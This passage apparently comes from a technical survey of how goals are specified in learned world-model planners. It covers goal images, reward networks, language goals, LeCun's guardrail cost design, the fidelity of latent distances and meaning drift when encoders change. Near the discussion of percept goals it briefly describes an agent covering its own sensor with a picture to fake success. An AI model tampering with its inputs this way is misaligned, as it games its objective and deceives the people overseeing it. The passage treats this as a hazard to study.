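| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the gap between 75 and 70 percent is not meaningful, but most of the other gaps are too large to attribute to chance. The comparison does not isolate the effect of planning, because the two systems also learned from very different data. In another comparison, run in one laboratory, Assran and colleagues used the same kind of search but replaced the world model with Cosmos, which generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never picked up and placed either object. Both systems grasped a box in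 20 percent of attempts.

In the hardest tasks, people gave the system intermediate images as well as a final one. For picking up and placing, it received three images in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. It worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. People had therefore already broken the task into stages, which is much of what STRIPS did automatically when it worked back from On(A,B) to Holding(A). Assran and colleagues say that without intermediate images the system would have to plan further ahead, which is hard because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

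The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked throughout. The system has to infer the arm's "left" and "forward" from the picture, often without seeing the arm's base. A badly placed camera can make the predictions inaccurate even when the goal image shows the correct goal. In one reaching test, the cost was lowest for a movement about half as long as the correct one. Replanning makes this error less serious because the arm can cover the remaining distance in later steps.

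### Rewards and sentences

Other planners with learned world models take their goal from a reward. In the simplest version, a network learns to estimate the reward of each latent state, and the planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted total. PlaNet, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2018, used the cross-entropy method for this search. The reward network is then the goal slot. It is a separate component that the planner uses, but it contains trained weights, whereas a STRIPS goal contained a formula.

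MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, searches with a learned model instead of the game's rules, which its predecessor AlphaZero used. It also learns to estimate reward and who will win. The rules still decide who wins the training games, but the search does not contain them. If the rules were changed after training so that delivering checkmate lost the game, the search would therefore stay the same, even on lines that end in mate.

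The Dreamer systems, which followed PlaNet, use the world model to train a policy. According to Zhou and colleagues, DreamerV3 predicts future states and rewards and trains the policy on these imagined sequences. Maes and colleagues point out that in systems of this type the finished policy acts directly and no longer needs the world model. As in Q-learning, the agent then does not use the reward when it acts.

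In principle, an engineer could keep the world model and train a new reward network for each new goal. How well this works depends on whether the latent states contain the information the new goal requires, since in many of these systems the reward also shapes the encoder. Zhou and colleagues tested this indirectly by training several such models on recordings without any reward and then planning towards goal images. TD-MPC2, which normally relies on reward to form its latent states, failed at every navigation and pushing task. It was not designed for such use, so the result does not show how well it performs its intended tasks, but it suggests that part of the goal's influence normally comes through the encoder. DreamerV3 did much better without reward, with 100 percent success in the maze and 30 percent on Push-T.

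A sentence would be a more natural way to give a planner its goal than a picture or a reward. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, added language goals to LeWorldModel, but first they had to repair the world model. Their test scenes contain several small objects and two coloured zones, so an instruction such as "push the purple object to the blue zone" has to pick out one object and one zone. A LeWorldModel trained on these scenes succeeded in 3 of 1,200 attempts, even with goal images, although the same design reaches 98 percent on Push-T. The small objects changed so little of the picture that the encoder had learned to leave them out, along with the pusher, so every plan received almost the same score. The team added a training task of inferring which action came between two successive latent states. This forced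 the encoder to register the effects of actions, and average success with goal images rose to 35 percent.

They then froze the repaired model and trained a small network to produce goals. The network takes the current latent state and a numerical summary of a sentence, and returns a goal latent state, which replaces the encoded picture in the planner's cost function. The planner stays the same. They trained the network on 40,000 simulated scenes that paired stages of a task with sentences describing them. When the task was only to move to a named zone, the planner succeeded 84 percent of the time with sentences and 100 percent with pictures. To check that the network used the colour word and had not merely learned where targets tend to be, the team swapped the two zones. The pusher still ended nearer the zone named in the sentence in all 300 trials.

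Pushing an object to a zone went much worse. On the two middle difficulty levels, the planner succeeded 6 and 4 percent of the time when the goal was a sentence, against 30 and 17 percent when it was a picture. Strohm and colleagues attribute the gap to the translation from words to numbers. "The red object is at the green zone" is true wherever the object sits in the zone and wherever the pusher is, but the cost formula needs a single latent state as its target. The sentence doesn't specify which one, so the network has to select it. Because the network also takes the current state as input, the same sentence can produce a different target a few steps later. Splitting the instruction into three sentences, one for each stage of the push, raised success to 25 percent on both levels, but most of this gain disappeared when the sentences used nouns absent from the training examples. A person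 can read and edit a sentence more easily than any other kind of goal in a learned planner, but the planner plans toward the network's translation of that sentence.

### LeCun's proposal for a written cost

The most developed plan for putting written goals into a learned planner comes from Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta when he published it. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent with separate modules for perception, prediction, memory and choosing actions, and a cost module that LeCun calls the driver of behaviour. The agent predicts the results of a proposed sequence of actions, computes their cost, revises the sequence to lower that cost, carries out the first action or first few, and starts again.

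The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost contains terms that designers write and that learning cannot alter. For a robot, these might measure excessive force on its joints, dangerous heat or a low battery. The critic is a trained network that estimates how much intrinsic cost lies further ahead than the agent can afford to predict, much as AlphaZero's network estimates the result of a game that the search has not finished. It can also supply learned costs for subgoals. A further module, the configurator, sets up the others for the task at hand, which includes deciding how much weight each term receives. For a predicted state s, the cost is

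C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

where the IC terms are intrinsic, the TC terms belong to the critic, and the configurator sets the weights u and v. The planner minimises the sum of C(s) over all the states it predicts.

That sum is an important difference from the planners that aim at a goal image, whose formula J = ‖z_H − z_g‖² scores only the final state. In his April 2026 lecture *World Models*, LeCun (2026) uses a task cost to score the final predicted state and "guardrail" costs, which implement safety constraints, to score the states along the way.

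Suppose a robot has to carry a hot pan across a kitchen. The short route ends exactly on target, for a task cost of 0, but takes the pan close to a child in two of the predicted states. The long route stays clear of the child but ends slightly off target, for a task cost of 1. A planner that scores only the final state picks the short route. If a guardrail adds 10 for each state in which the pan is near a person, the short route has a total cost of 20 and the long route still has a total cost of 1, so the planner picks the long route.

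The weights matter as much as the terms. If the configurator multiplied this guardrail by 0.01, the short route would cost 0.2 and the planner would choose it again, even though the guardrail itself hadn't changed. LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour, but the 2022 design fixes only the terms and lets the configurator set their weights. A designer who wanted firm guardrails would have to fix the weights too.

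Some of LeCun's terms are also much easier to write than others. A battery gauge gives a number that a rule can use directly. He also suggests drives that reward the agent when it perceives joy in nearby people and make their pain unpleasant to it. Nobody has a written test for joy, so a term like that would need to include a trained recogniser, and people would understand what the term measured only as well as they understood the recogniser. Even the rule about the pan needs something that finds the pan and the child in a latent state. If the encoder keeps learning, a fixed rule may also end up scoring different situations.

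The design allows the agent to act without planning. A policy can learn to copy the actions that the planner chose, which makes practised skills fast and reduces the computation they need. The policy then acts without using the world model or the cost function, so a guardrail would affect its actions only through the plans it had copied.

LeCun compares three ways to specify an agent's behaviour. People can program each response, train the agent on examples, or give it an objective and let it work out the actions. He argues that stating an objective takes far less engineering than programming a whole behaviour, and that it holds up better when conditions change because the agent can find another way to the same end. Shakey did this on a small scale when it found a new route to the door that BOX2 was supposed to block. A learned world model would extend this advantage to places nobody has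 written rules for. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun adds that a system without such planning needs training for every kind of situation it may meet, and that there are always more situations than anyone can cover. A planner needs only a description of the target state and a model good enough to search with.

A similar argument applies to control. An agent that chooses actions by minimising a cost takes its constraints into account each time it plans, even in situations its designers never considered. If the constraints are separate terms, people can inspect them and add new ones without retraining the world model. AMI Labs, a research company whose founders include LeCun, says it is building systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan "subject to safety guardrails", for uses such as industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. The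 case for guardrails does not depend on the claim, also made in LeCun's lecture, that large language models are not a route to human-level AI. It does depend on the predictions being accurate and on the written terms measuring what their authors intended. It is open to dispute whether a planner that searches hard for low scores would stay within that intent.

Researchers have built parts of this design. When LeCun first outlined it, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed training the critic and building the configurator among the open questions. Four years later, LeCun still presented the complete architecture as a "long-term vision". The planning results in his lecture came from DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel, which have the encoder, the predictor and the search over actions. Their cost function is the distance to a goal image, and they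 have no intrinsic cost terms, critic or configurator. The lecture illustrates planning at several levels with a trip from an office in New York to Paris. The top level sets the subgoal of getting to the airport, and the level below works out how to find a taxi. In the V-JEPA 2-AC experiments, however, people provided the subgoals as images.

The closest thing to a guardrail in these experiments is a limit on how far V-JEPA 2-AC may move the arm in one action, about 13 centimetres. Like a guardrail, it was written by people and applies to every step of a plan, but Assran and colleagues introduced it because the training data rarely included larger movements. It restricts the actions and does not score the predicted states, so it could not keep a pan away from a child. The robot results are good evidence that a planner can use a learned model to pursue a goal given as a picture, but the experiments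 did not test whether guardrails written over latent states would work.

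## Can people tell what a goal inside a learned model asks for?

People can see what a goal image shows, but not how much each part of it affects the planner's cost. Suppose someone who cares only about a cup supplies a photograph of it on a plate, with the robot's gripper and some shadows also in view. The cost function compares whole latent states, so an outcome can score well by matching the cup, the gripper or the shadows. The formula On(A,B) avoids this problem because it mentions only the two blocks.

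Editing the goal has the same weakness. If someone replaces the goal photograph with one that shows the cup a little further left, the robot will move the cup only if the cost depends on the cup's position strongly enough to outweigh the other differences between the pictures.

Roboticists have run into this problem. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) compares several cost functions for a planner that controls a robot arm. When the cost was a distance between learned image features, the planner moved the arm toward its position in an example of success instead of doing the task. A cost based on raw pixels had much the same result. According to *Know Thyself* (2021), this often happens because the arm accounts for most of the cost. People therefore usually have to photograph the robot in a plausible pose for the finished task, even when they only want it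 to move an object.

*DOCK* (2026) reports similar trouble with recent encoders on 21 tasks. A planner that measured distance between a frozen encoder's features solved at most 9 tasks and left the object an average of 30 centimetres or more from its goal. With a cost function learned from object representations, the planner solved 15, as many as with an ideal reference cost function. V-JEPA 2-AC solved one, though errors in its predictor also contributed to that result. With one encoder, distance over the whole image ranked candidate plans better when the arm was visible (a correlation of 0.20) than when it was not (0.05), which is consistent with the distance depending mostly on the robot and background.

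People can avoid some of this by marking which part of the image matters. *Visual Foresight* (2018) describes a planner that lets the user pick a pixel on an object and the place where it should end up. The planner can then ignore every other pixel, so clutter does not affect it and the user knows what the goal depends on. But users cannot express "put the cup in front of the plate, wherever the plate is" by marking a pixel. For such goals, *Visual Foresight* uses a classifier trained on a few example images of success. The classifier can learn to disregard the robot's arm, but people then have to find out what it learned.

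### What the latent state contains and what the cost measures

One might hope to settle the matter by checking whether the latent state contains the cup's position. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, show that this is not enough. (JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture, is a family of models that predict latent states instead of pixels. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM both belong to it.)

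For each task, Hu and colleagues took about 1.1 million pairs of images that the models had not seen in training and computed two distances for each pair. The first was the squared distance between the latent states, which the planner minimises. The second was the squared distance between the true task states recorded by the simulator, which on Push-T consist of the pusher's position and the block's position and angle. They then ranked the pairs by each distance and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated.

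They also trained probes, which are small models that predict a known quantity from a latent state. A probe's score, R², is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the quantity's average. The table gives the average score of a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the latent state.

| Task | Correlation, LeWorldModel | Correlation, DINO-WM | Probe score, LeWorldModel | Probe score, DINO-WM |
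|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (push a block) | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.923 | 0.867 |
| Reacher (jointed arm) | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| Cube (move a cube) | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.811 | 0.845 |
| Two-Room (navigation) | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| PointMaze (navigation) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

On Reacher, a probe can recover the arm's joint angles from LeWorldModel almost perfectly, but the distance between two latent states is a poor measure of how far apart the arm's positions are. Probes generally recover this kind of information well. The main exception is on Cube, where the linear probe scored −0.26, worse than guessing the average, on one of the two numbers that encode the gripper's rotation. The latent state therefore seems to have partly lost the rotation.

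To explain how a cost can neglect information that a probe finds easily, Hu and colleagues describe each latent state by its coordinates along perpendicular directions, chosen so that the coordinates are uncorrelated. The planner's cost is then a sum with one term per direction:

J = (c₁ − g₁)² + (c₂ − g₂)² + …

Here c stands for the predicted outcome's coordinates and g for the goal's. The metric leverage of a direction is its average contribution to the squared distance between two randomly chosen latent states. If the coordinate along that direction has variance λ, the leverage is 2λ, because each state contributes its own variance to the difference. A direction along which latent states vary little therefore has little effect on the cost. A probe can still read that direction by multiplying its small values by a large weight, but the cost formula weights every direction equally.

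They then prove that the gap can be as wide as one likes. Even if a linear probe recovers the task state exactly, the correlation between latent distance and task-state distance can be arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs an example. Suppose a latent state has 10 numbers, all independent and bell-shaped. Eight have variance 1 and have nothing to do with the task. The other two are the task variables multiplied by α = 0.3, so they have variance 0.09. Dividing them by 0.3 recovers the task state with no error. But the eight irrelevant numbers contribute 8 × 2 = 16 to the average squared distance, while the two relevant ones contribute 2 × 0.18 = 0.36, or about 2 percent. The correlation between the two squared distances is

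(1 + 8 / (α⁴ × 2))^(−1/2) = (1 + 8 / (0.0081 × 2))^(−1/2) ≈ 0.045

This is the ordinary correlation between the distances themselves, whereas the table uses ranks.

A planner with this latent state can choose badly even if it predicts perfectly. Suppose the goal is 0 in every coordinate. One plan gets both task variables right but misses one irrelevant number by 1, so its squared latent error is 1. Another plan misses a task variable by 3, which is a very large error for a variable with a standard deviation of 1, and matches everything else. Its latent error is only 0.9, or 0.81 when squared, so the planner picks the second plan.

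LeWorldModel's training encourages an imbalance of this kind. The loss term that prevents collapse pushes latent states to spread equally in all 192 directions. If the spread were perfectly equal, and the six numbers that describe Push-T's task state took up six of those directions, they would account for about 3 percent of the average squared distance. Real latent states don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation suggests why a regulariser that doesn't take the task into account can leave the task with little weight.

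### Aligning the distance with the task

Hu and colleagues' remedy, SCALE, adds a term to LeWorldModel's training objective. At each training step, it samples 4,096 pairs of images and penalises the model when latent distance and task-state distance correlate poorly. The simulator supplies the task state during training only, and the planner still works from images alone. The rank correlation rose to between 0.53 and 0.80 on the five tasks.

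They also built a control that uses the same task-state information to train an extra network, which decodes the task state from the latent state. This pushes the encoder to keep that information but does not require it to affect distances. The task state became highly decodable, more so than with SCALE on Push-T and Cube, but the correlations stayed within 0.05 of LeWorldModel's. The success rates below come from a refined version of the cross-entropy method and are averaged over five search budgets, some very small.

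| Task | LeWorldModel | SCALE | Decoding control | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 63.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 51.7% |
| Reacher | 78.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Cube | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| Two-Room | 82.5% | 92.7% | 83.3% | 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 80.9% | 83.4% | 78.7% | 90.4% |

SCALE improved on LeWorldModel in every task, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points with this search and by 0.3 to 11.7 with the ordinary cross-entropy method. The control helped less on four tasks and made PointMaze worse. This is fairly good evidence that aligning distances helps in a way that decodability alone does not. On Push-T, however, the control did slightly better than SCALE, with a correlation of only 0.18. Hu and colleagues suggest that precise recovery of the block's pose matters more on that task.

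Success also depends on much more than alignment. With the largest search budget, LeWorldModel solved 86 percent of Push-T trials despite its correlation of 0.13. DINO-WM's distances match the task state much better on Push-T, but it succeeded less often, and its relative prediction error over a full plan was about eight times LeWorldModel's. Hu and colleagues prove a bound that fits this result. Among a given set of candidate plans, the chosen plan can be worse than the best one by at most the sum of two terms. One term shrinks as the distances align, and the other shrinks as the predictions improve.

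The measured correlation also depends on which pairs of images are compared. *Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.65 on Push-T between LeWorldModel's latent distance and the number of steps between two moments of the same recording. The tests of LeWorldModel set goals only 25 steps ahead, so the planner may rarely need the comparisons for which latent distance is least accurate.

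A high success rate is weak evidence that people can read the goal correctly. A planner can succeed because the features that dominate its cost happen to change together with the ones people care about, as when the arm has to be near the block in order to push it. If they stop changing together in a new setting, the planner will follow the features that affect its cost most. SCALE makes the goal somewhat more readable because people choose the variables in the task state, so they have a list of what the distance should reflect. But a correlation of 0.53 still leaves much of the distance unexplained.

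### Distance to the goal and progress towards it

Latent distance can also mislead a planner whose model represents everything relevant. If an agent is just across a wall from its goal, the latent distance is small because its position is almost correct, but the agent has to move away from the goal to reach the door. Many researchers tried to fix this problem in 2026. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) notes that much of the work following LeWorldModel starts by observing that straight-line latent distance fails to measure progress. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that the search ranks its candidates by that distance alone, so nothing else can correct a misleading score.

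Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, add a network that estimates whether one latent state is reachable from another within a given number of steps. They train it on recordings. If a state appears 12 steps after another, the pair counts as reachable for a budget of 12 or more and unreachable for a smaller one. They also train the predictor on several steps at a time, since planners use it that way. The planner then gives a discount to plans that pass through a state from which the goal looks reachable in the steps that remain:

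cost = J × (1 − λR)

where R is the estimated reachability, between 0 and 1, λ sets the size of the discount, and a small floor keeps the cost above zero. Suppose one plan stops at the wall, with J = 2 and R = 0, while another passes through the doorway, with J = 5 and R = 0.8. With λ = 0.85, the costs are 2 and 5 × 0.32 = 1.6, so the planner heads for the doorway.

On a task with a wall and a door, the new training raised the success rate from 52.8 to 74.8 percent, and the full method reached 83.6 percent. On Push-T, which has no wall to go around, the success rate fell from 91.2 to 90.8 percent, a difference well within the noise. The recordings limit the method because a recorded route may be longer than necessary, which teaches the network to overestimate the number of steps needed.

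In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) train the encoder itself so that latent distance to the goal approximates the total penalty for reaching it, which grows with every step spent away from the goal. In their best version, the distance from one state to another can differ from the distance back. This version raised success from 55 to 71 percent in a walled room where the agent takes small steps, and from 54 to 63 percent in mazes the model had not seen. They acknowledge that the learned distances are inaccurate, especially between states that are far apart, because training samples few such pairs and the signal from them is weak.

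Bai and Xiong learn a separate cost function from the number of steps between moments in a recording. On Push-T, its correlation with step order was 0.95, compared with 0.65 for plain latent distance. Planning with it raised success in the two-room world from 97.4 to 100 percent. For tasks where a robot must touch and move objects, however, they plan with plain latent distance and use the step counts only in training, which gained 14.2 points on Cube. The best cost function therefore depends on the task, even when the training method is the same.

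Other researchers leave the world model alone and change only the cost. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) argues that LeWorldModel's cost fails to measure progress and that the latent state contains noise from the regulariser and details irrelevant to the task. It computes the distance after projecting latent states onto directions that reflect the task's dynamics. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) fits a small adapter on top of a frozen encoder. In a simple room with a wall, the adapted distance agrees closely with the length of the shortest legal route, even when the wall and doorway move. The general idea is older. In *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances* (2020), a learned estimate of the distance to a goal outperformed straight-line latent distance on every object-pushing task.

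These repairs only partly help people read a goal. A cost that estimates the number of steps to the goal uses a unit people understand, unlike raw latent distance. But the goal is still to reproduce the whole picture, including the arm, and each feature now counts according to how long it takes to put right. Nobody can tell from the goal image which of these costs a system uses. Two planners given the same image but different costs may pursue noticeably different outcomes when neither can match it exactly.

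Existing single scores for how well a model supports planning have gaps. *VIScore* (2026) proposes one that correlates at 0.88 with planning success across its main tests, but the relationship reverses on Cube. Success there depends on whether the gripper grasps the cube, which the score does not measure.

### Models trained only on reward

People can at least inspect a goal image, because they supply it. MuZero and similar planners have no such image, and their training doesn't require a latent state to resemble the scene. Researchers train the encoder and predictor to predict the reward, the value (an estimate of the total reward to come) and the policy (the moves that the search will favour). If two situations agree on all three, now and after every sequence of actions, this training doesn't require the model to distinguish them. A warehouse robot rewarded only for delivering parcels could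 therefore work without representing whether the parcels are upright. If its owner later wanted them upright, the latent state might not contain the information needed to specify that goal.

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, examined what such training produces in a very simple case. Their agent controlled a car that has to build up speed by rocking back and forth before it can climb out of a valley. Only two quantities describe the car, its position and its speed, and the latent state had four numbers. When they plotted the latent states for every combination of position and speed, they could recognise the original grid, although the researchers had never trained the model to reproduce it. The model had bent and stretched the grid, however. States with similar value lay close together, while neighbouring positions and speeds could lie far apart if the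 car needed a long manoeuvre to get from one to the other. Latent distance therefore reflected progress fairly well, but progress towards the one goal on which the researchers had trained the agent.

They also computed the latent states of a successful run in two ways, by encoding each real observation and by encoding only the first and predicting the rest. The two paths should have coincided, but across experiments they repeatedly lay in different regions of the latent space. This could make plans hard to read, because a probe trained on encoded observations could be unreliable on the predicted states, which are the ones a planner evaluates.

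Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into a picture. They used two board games, Gomoku and Go on a small board, and three Atari video games. In the board games, the decoder placed the stones accurately for positions like those in recent training games. It was less accurate on the video games, where it blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and left out the ball that the player has to bounce against bricks in Breakout. Pictures of predicted states got worse the further ahead the prediction went. In the board games, they stayed fairly accurate for a few steps but were blurred after 20.

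The missing ball shows how a decoder can mislead. The agent averaged 359 points in Breakout, which it could hardly have done without knowing roughly where the ball was, so its latent state almost certainly contained that information. The decoder was trained to reproduce pixels accurately, and the ball covers very few of them. A person relying on the decoded picture would conclude that the agent had no information about the most important object in the game. Guei and colleagues also trained the decoder jointly with the rest of the model, which makes these models slightly different from ordinary MuZero. Playing strength changed little in most of the games, which suggests the comparison is fair.

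*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's learned model predicts reward correctly for behaviour other than the agent's own, using a pole-balancing task, a lunar lander and Breakout. From many situations, the researchers ran every short sequence of actions through both the learned model and the true environment and compared the total rewards. The model did best on sequences that the agent was likely to choose, and its errors grew as the sequences became less likely. The researchers then ran MuZero's search without the learned policy that normally guides it. On the pole-balancing task, this unguided search found good plans much more efficiently with the true environment than with the learned model. On the lunar lander and Breakout, it failed completely with the learned model. In normal use, the policy keeps the search among familiar actions,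 where the model's predictions are better.

The result from He and colleagues matters for the editable test, although they did not change any goals. A new goal usually requires actions that the agent had no reason to take before, and the model is least reliable for those actions. Replacing MuZero's reward network could therefore fail to produce the intended behaviour, much as reversing the checkmate rule in AlphaZero would.

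### What probes and decoders can restore

Probes are most informative when they fail, because failure can show that the latent state lacks information a goal needs. Strohm and colleagues tried to recover the pusher's position from the latent state in pushing scenes where LeWorldModel had failed to track the small objects. The probe's error was 163 pixels, about the same as always guessing the average position. No goal about the pusher could have worked with that model, whatever goal image it was given. After they repaired the encoder, the error fell to 8.5 pixels. But a probe can also fail because it is badly trained. Hu and colleagues' neural-network probes, which had only limited training, generally scored lower than their linear probes on the same latent states.

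A successful probe shows that the model contains a piece of information, but not that the cost depends on it. Hu and colleagues often found one without the other. Probes also need examples labelled with the quantity being tested, so they cover only the quantities somebody thought to test. Shakey's designers listed the properties their model could represent before the robot ran. People who probe a learned model have to guess at such a list afterwards, and may never think to test for sunlight or shadows.

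A decoder needs no list. It can show the outcome the planner predicts, and a person may notice that the cup has ended up on its side. If the decoder works on predicted states as well as encoded ones, this restores some of what Shakey's operators had when they printed the facts in the model. But like a goal image, the picture does not show how much each part contributed to the plan's score.

People can find out what a goal inside a learned model specifies only by testing the cost function itself. *Know Thyself* does this with a sequence of images from a feasible route to the goal. As the robot advanced, the pixel cost did not fall, but a cost that treated the robot and its surroundings separately did. Strohm and colleagues ran a comparable test on goals given as sentences. When they named a colour absent from the scene, the success rate dropped from about 25 to 2.5 percent. When they blanked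 out the sentence, the planner succeeded once in 400 trials.

The owner of the robot with the cup could run a similar test by changing one feature of the scene at a time and computing the cost of each new picture against the original goal. Suppose that moving the cup five centimetres raises the cost by 0.4 and moving the gripper five centimetres raises it by 2. If the planner had to leave one of them five centimetres out of place, it would leave the cup. To change this, the owner could crop the gripper out, adjust the cost or choose another encoder. The figures would hold only for the features tested and for similar scenes, because the same movement can change the latent state by a different amount in other scenes.

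## Does a goal keep its meaning when the world model changes?

If the encoder keeps learning, the same photograph in the goal slot can come to favour different outcomes. This is meaning drift, where the real situations that satisfy a goal change although nobody has changed the goal slot. Shakey's hand-written goals were largely safe from it, but a learned planner's goal gets most of its meaning from the encoder and the predictor, which further training can change. The robot owner who measured how strongly the cost responds to the cup and the gripper would therefore have to repeat the measurements whenever the networks changed.

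### A corridor with five places

The problem is older than these planners. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that has a goal defined in terms of its ontology and then adopts a better ontology. The old goal may have no clear meaning in the new terms, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms.

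de Blanc writes the goal as a utility function U, which gives every state in the old ontology a number. His remedy is a map φ from new states to old ones. The agent scores a new state by translating it into old terms and looking up the old utility, which gives the translated goal U∘φ ("first φ, then U"). One new state may correspond partly to several old ones, so φ gives probabilities, and the new utility is an average:

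U∘φ(new state) = sum over old states of φ(old state, given new state) × U(old state)

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map in the other direction and looks for a pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, apply the old rule for that action and translate the result back. If the maps are good, the result is close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings. A program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

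De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four places. The agent can move left or right, and its sensor tells it only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The agent then learns that the corridor has five places. The program found several solutions, and de Blanc published the best of ten runs. The second column of the table below gives his map, and the last two show it applied to two goals.

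| New place | Matching old place | Utility for the goal "right end" | Utility for the goal "third place" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's own goal, "right end", translates well between the two models. The right end has its own sensor reading in both, so the program can match it with little difficulty.

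The goal "third place" does worse. The new third place gets only 0.496, while the fourth gets 1, so the agent would go and stand in the fourth. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the person wanted. In the old corridor, the third place from the left was also the place next to the right end, and the map preserved the second description. That would suit someone who wanted the agent near the right-hand door, but not someone who had put a charger two steps from the left wall. The original goal did not distinguish between the two descriptions because they picked out the same place in the old ontology.

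The map is also least accurate in the middle, because a model with four places cannot fully reproduce the behaviour of one with five. In the new model, moving right from the third place always leads to the fourth. Predicting the same move through the old model, with de Blanc's numbers, gives a 36 percent chance of the fourth place, 14 percent of staying in the third and 50 percent of already being at the right end. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large ontologies. It shows what a translation has to do, but nobody could apply it directly to a latent state of 192 numbers.

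Stuart Armstrong calls a wider family of such cases "model splintering". An idea that made sense in one imperfect model can become ambiguous when an agent or its designers move to another. The post *model splintering formalism* defines a model by a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution, which lets people describe exactly what changed between two models. In the corridor, the fifth place appeared as a new feature value, and "third place" became ambiguous.

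Goals can keep their meaning through some changes to a world model. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that people value things in high-level models, such as tables and chairs, and can therefore keep their values when their knowledge of physics changes completely. Someone who wants a cup on a plate does not have to reconsider after learning what porcelain is made of. Demski and Garrabrant leave open what happens when the high-level model itself changes. Planners that aim at a goal image are less protected, because their cost function compares whole latent states. Any change in how the encoder represents a scene, even one that a person would consider a detail, can change the cost.

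An agent's goal would not need translating if people defined it over percepts, the raw inputs the agent receives. The possible inputs stay the same whatever ontology the agent uses to explain them. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, works this way and tries to maximise the numbers arriving on a reward channel. In the corridor, the goal "receive the right-end reading" would not change when the agent discovered the fifth place. But de Blanc rejects this idea because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. The agent's inputs are only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate the inputs. If the corridor agent could reach its own sensor, it might cover the sensor with a picture of the right-hand wall.

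A goal photograph resembles a percept goal in that the picture never changes, but its meaning still depends on the encoder because the planner compares latent states. A cost function computed directly from pixels would remove that dependence, but would bring back the problems roboticists had with such functions.

### How a goal drifts in a learned planner

Three changes to an encoder can alter a goal's meaning, and each needs a different remedy. The toy examples below all use the usual cost, the squared distance between latent states.

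In the simplest case, a goal changes meaning because its stored coordinates are out of date. Suppose a photograph of a cup on a plate encodes to (2, 1), and the system stores those coordinates as its goal. A scene with the cup on the floor encodes to (1, −2), at a squared distance of 1² + 3² = 10 from the goal. Further training then rotates the whole latent space by a quarter turn, so the cup on the plate encodes to (−1, 2) and the cup on the floor to (2, 1). The plate scene is now at a squared distance of 10 from the stored goal and the floor scene at 0, so a planner that minimizes this distance puts the cup on the floor. Keeping the photograph and encoding it again after every update fixes the problem. The goal becomes (−1, 2), and both distances return to their old values because a rotation leaves all distances between scenes unchanged.

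Re-encoding the goal does not help if training changes how much each feature counts. Suppose the latent state has one number for the cup's position and one for the gripper's, and the encoder multiplies the cup's position by 2 and the gripper's by 1. The planner has to choose between two imperfect outcomes. If the cup is in the right place and the gripper is 2 units off, the squared error is (1 × 2)² = 4. If the gripper is in the right place and the cup is 2 units off, it is (2 × 2)² = 16. The planner therefore puts the cup in the right place. If later training changes the multipliers to 0.5 for the cup and 2 for the gripper, the errors become 16 and 1, and the planner puts the gripper in the right place instead. A perfect match has zero error under either encoder, so the change matters only when the planner has to compromise.

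Finally, a category can split or disappear. Suppose an early encoder outputs one number, which is 1 when there is a cup on the plate and 0 otherwise. After more training, it outputs two numbers, one for a full cup and one for an empty cup. The goal photograph happens to show a full cup, so it now encodes to (1, 0).

| Outcome | Cost before the split | Cost after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Full cup on the plate | 0 | 0 |
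| Empty cup on the plate | 0 | 2 |
| No cup on the plate | 1 | 1 |

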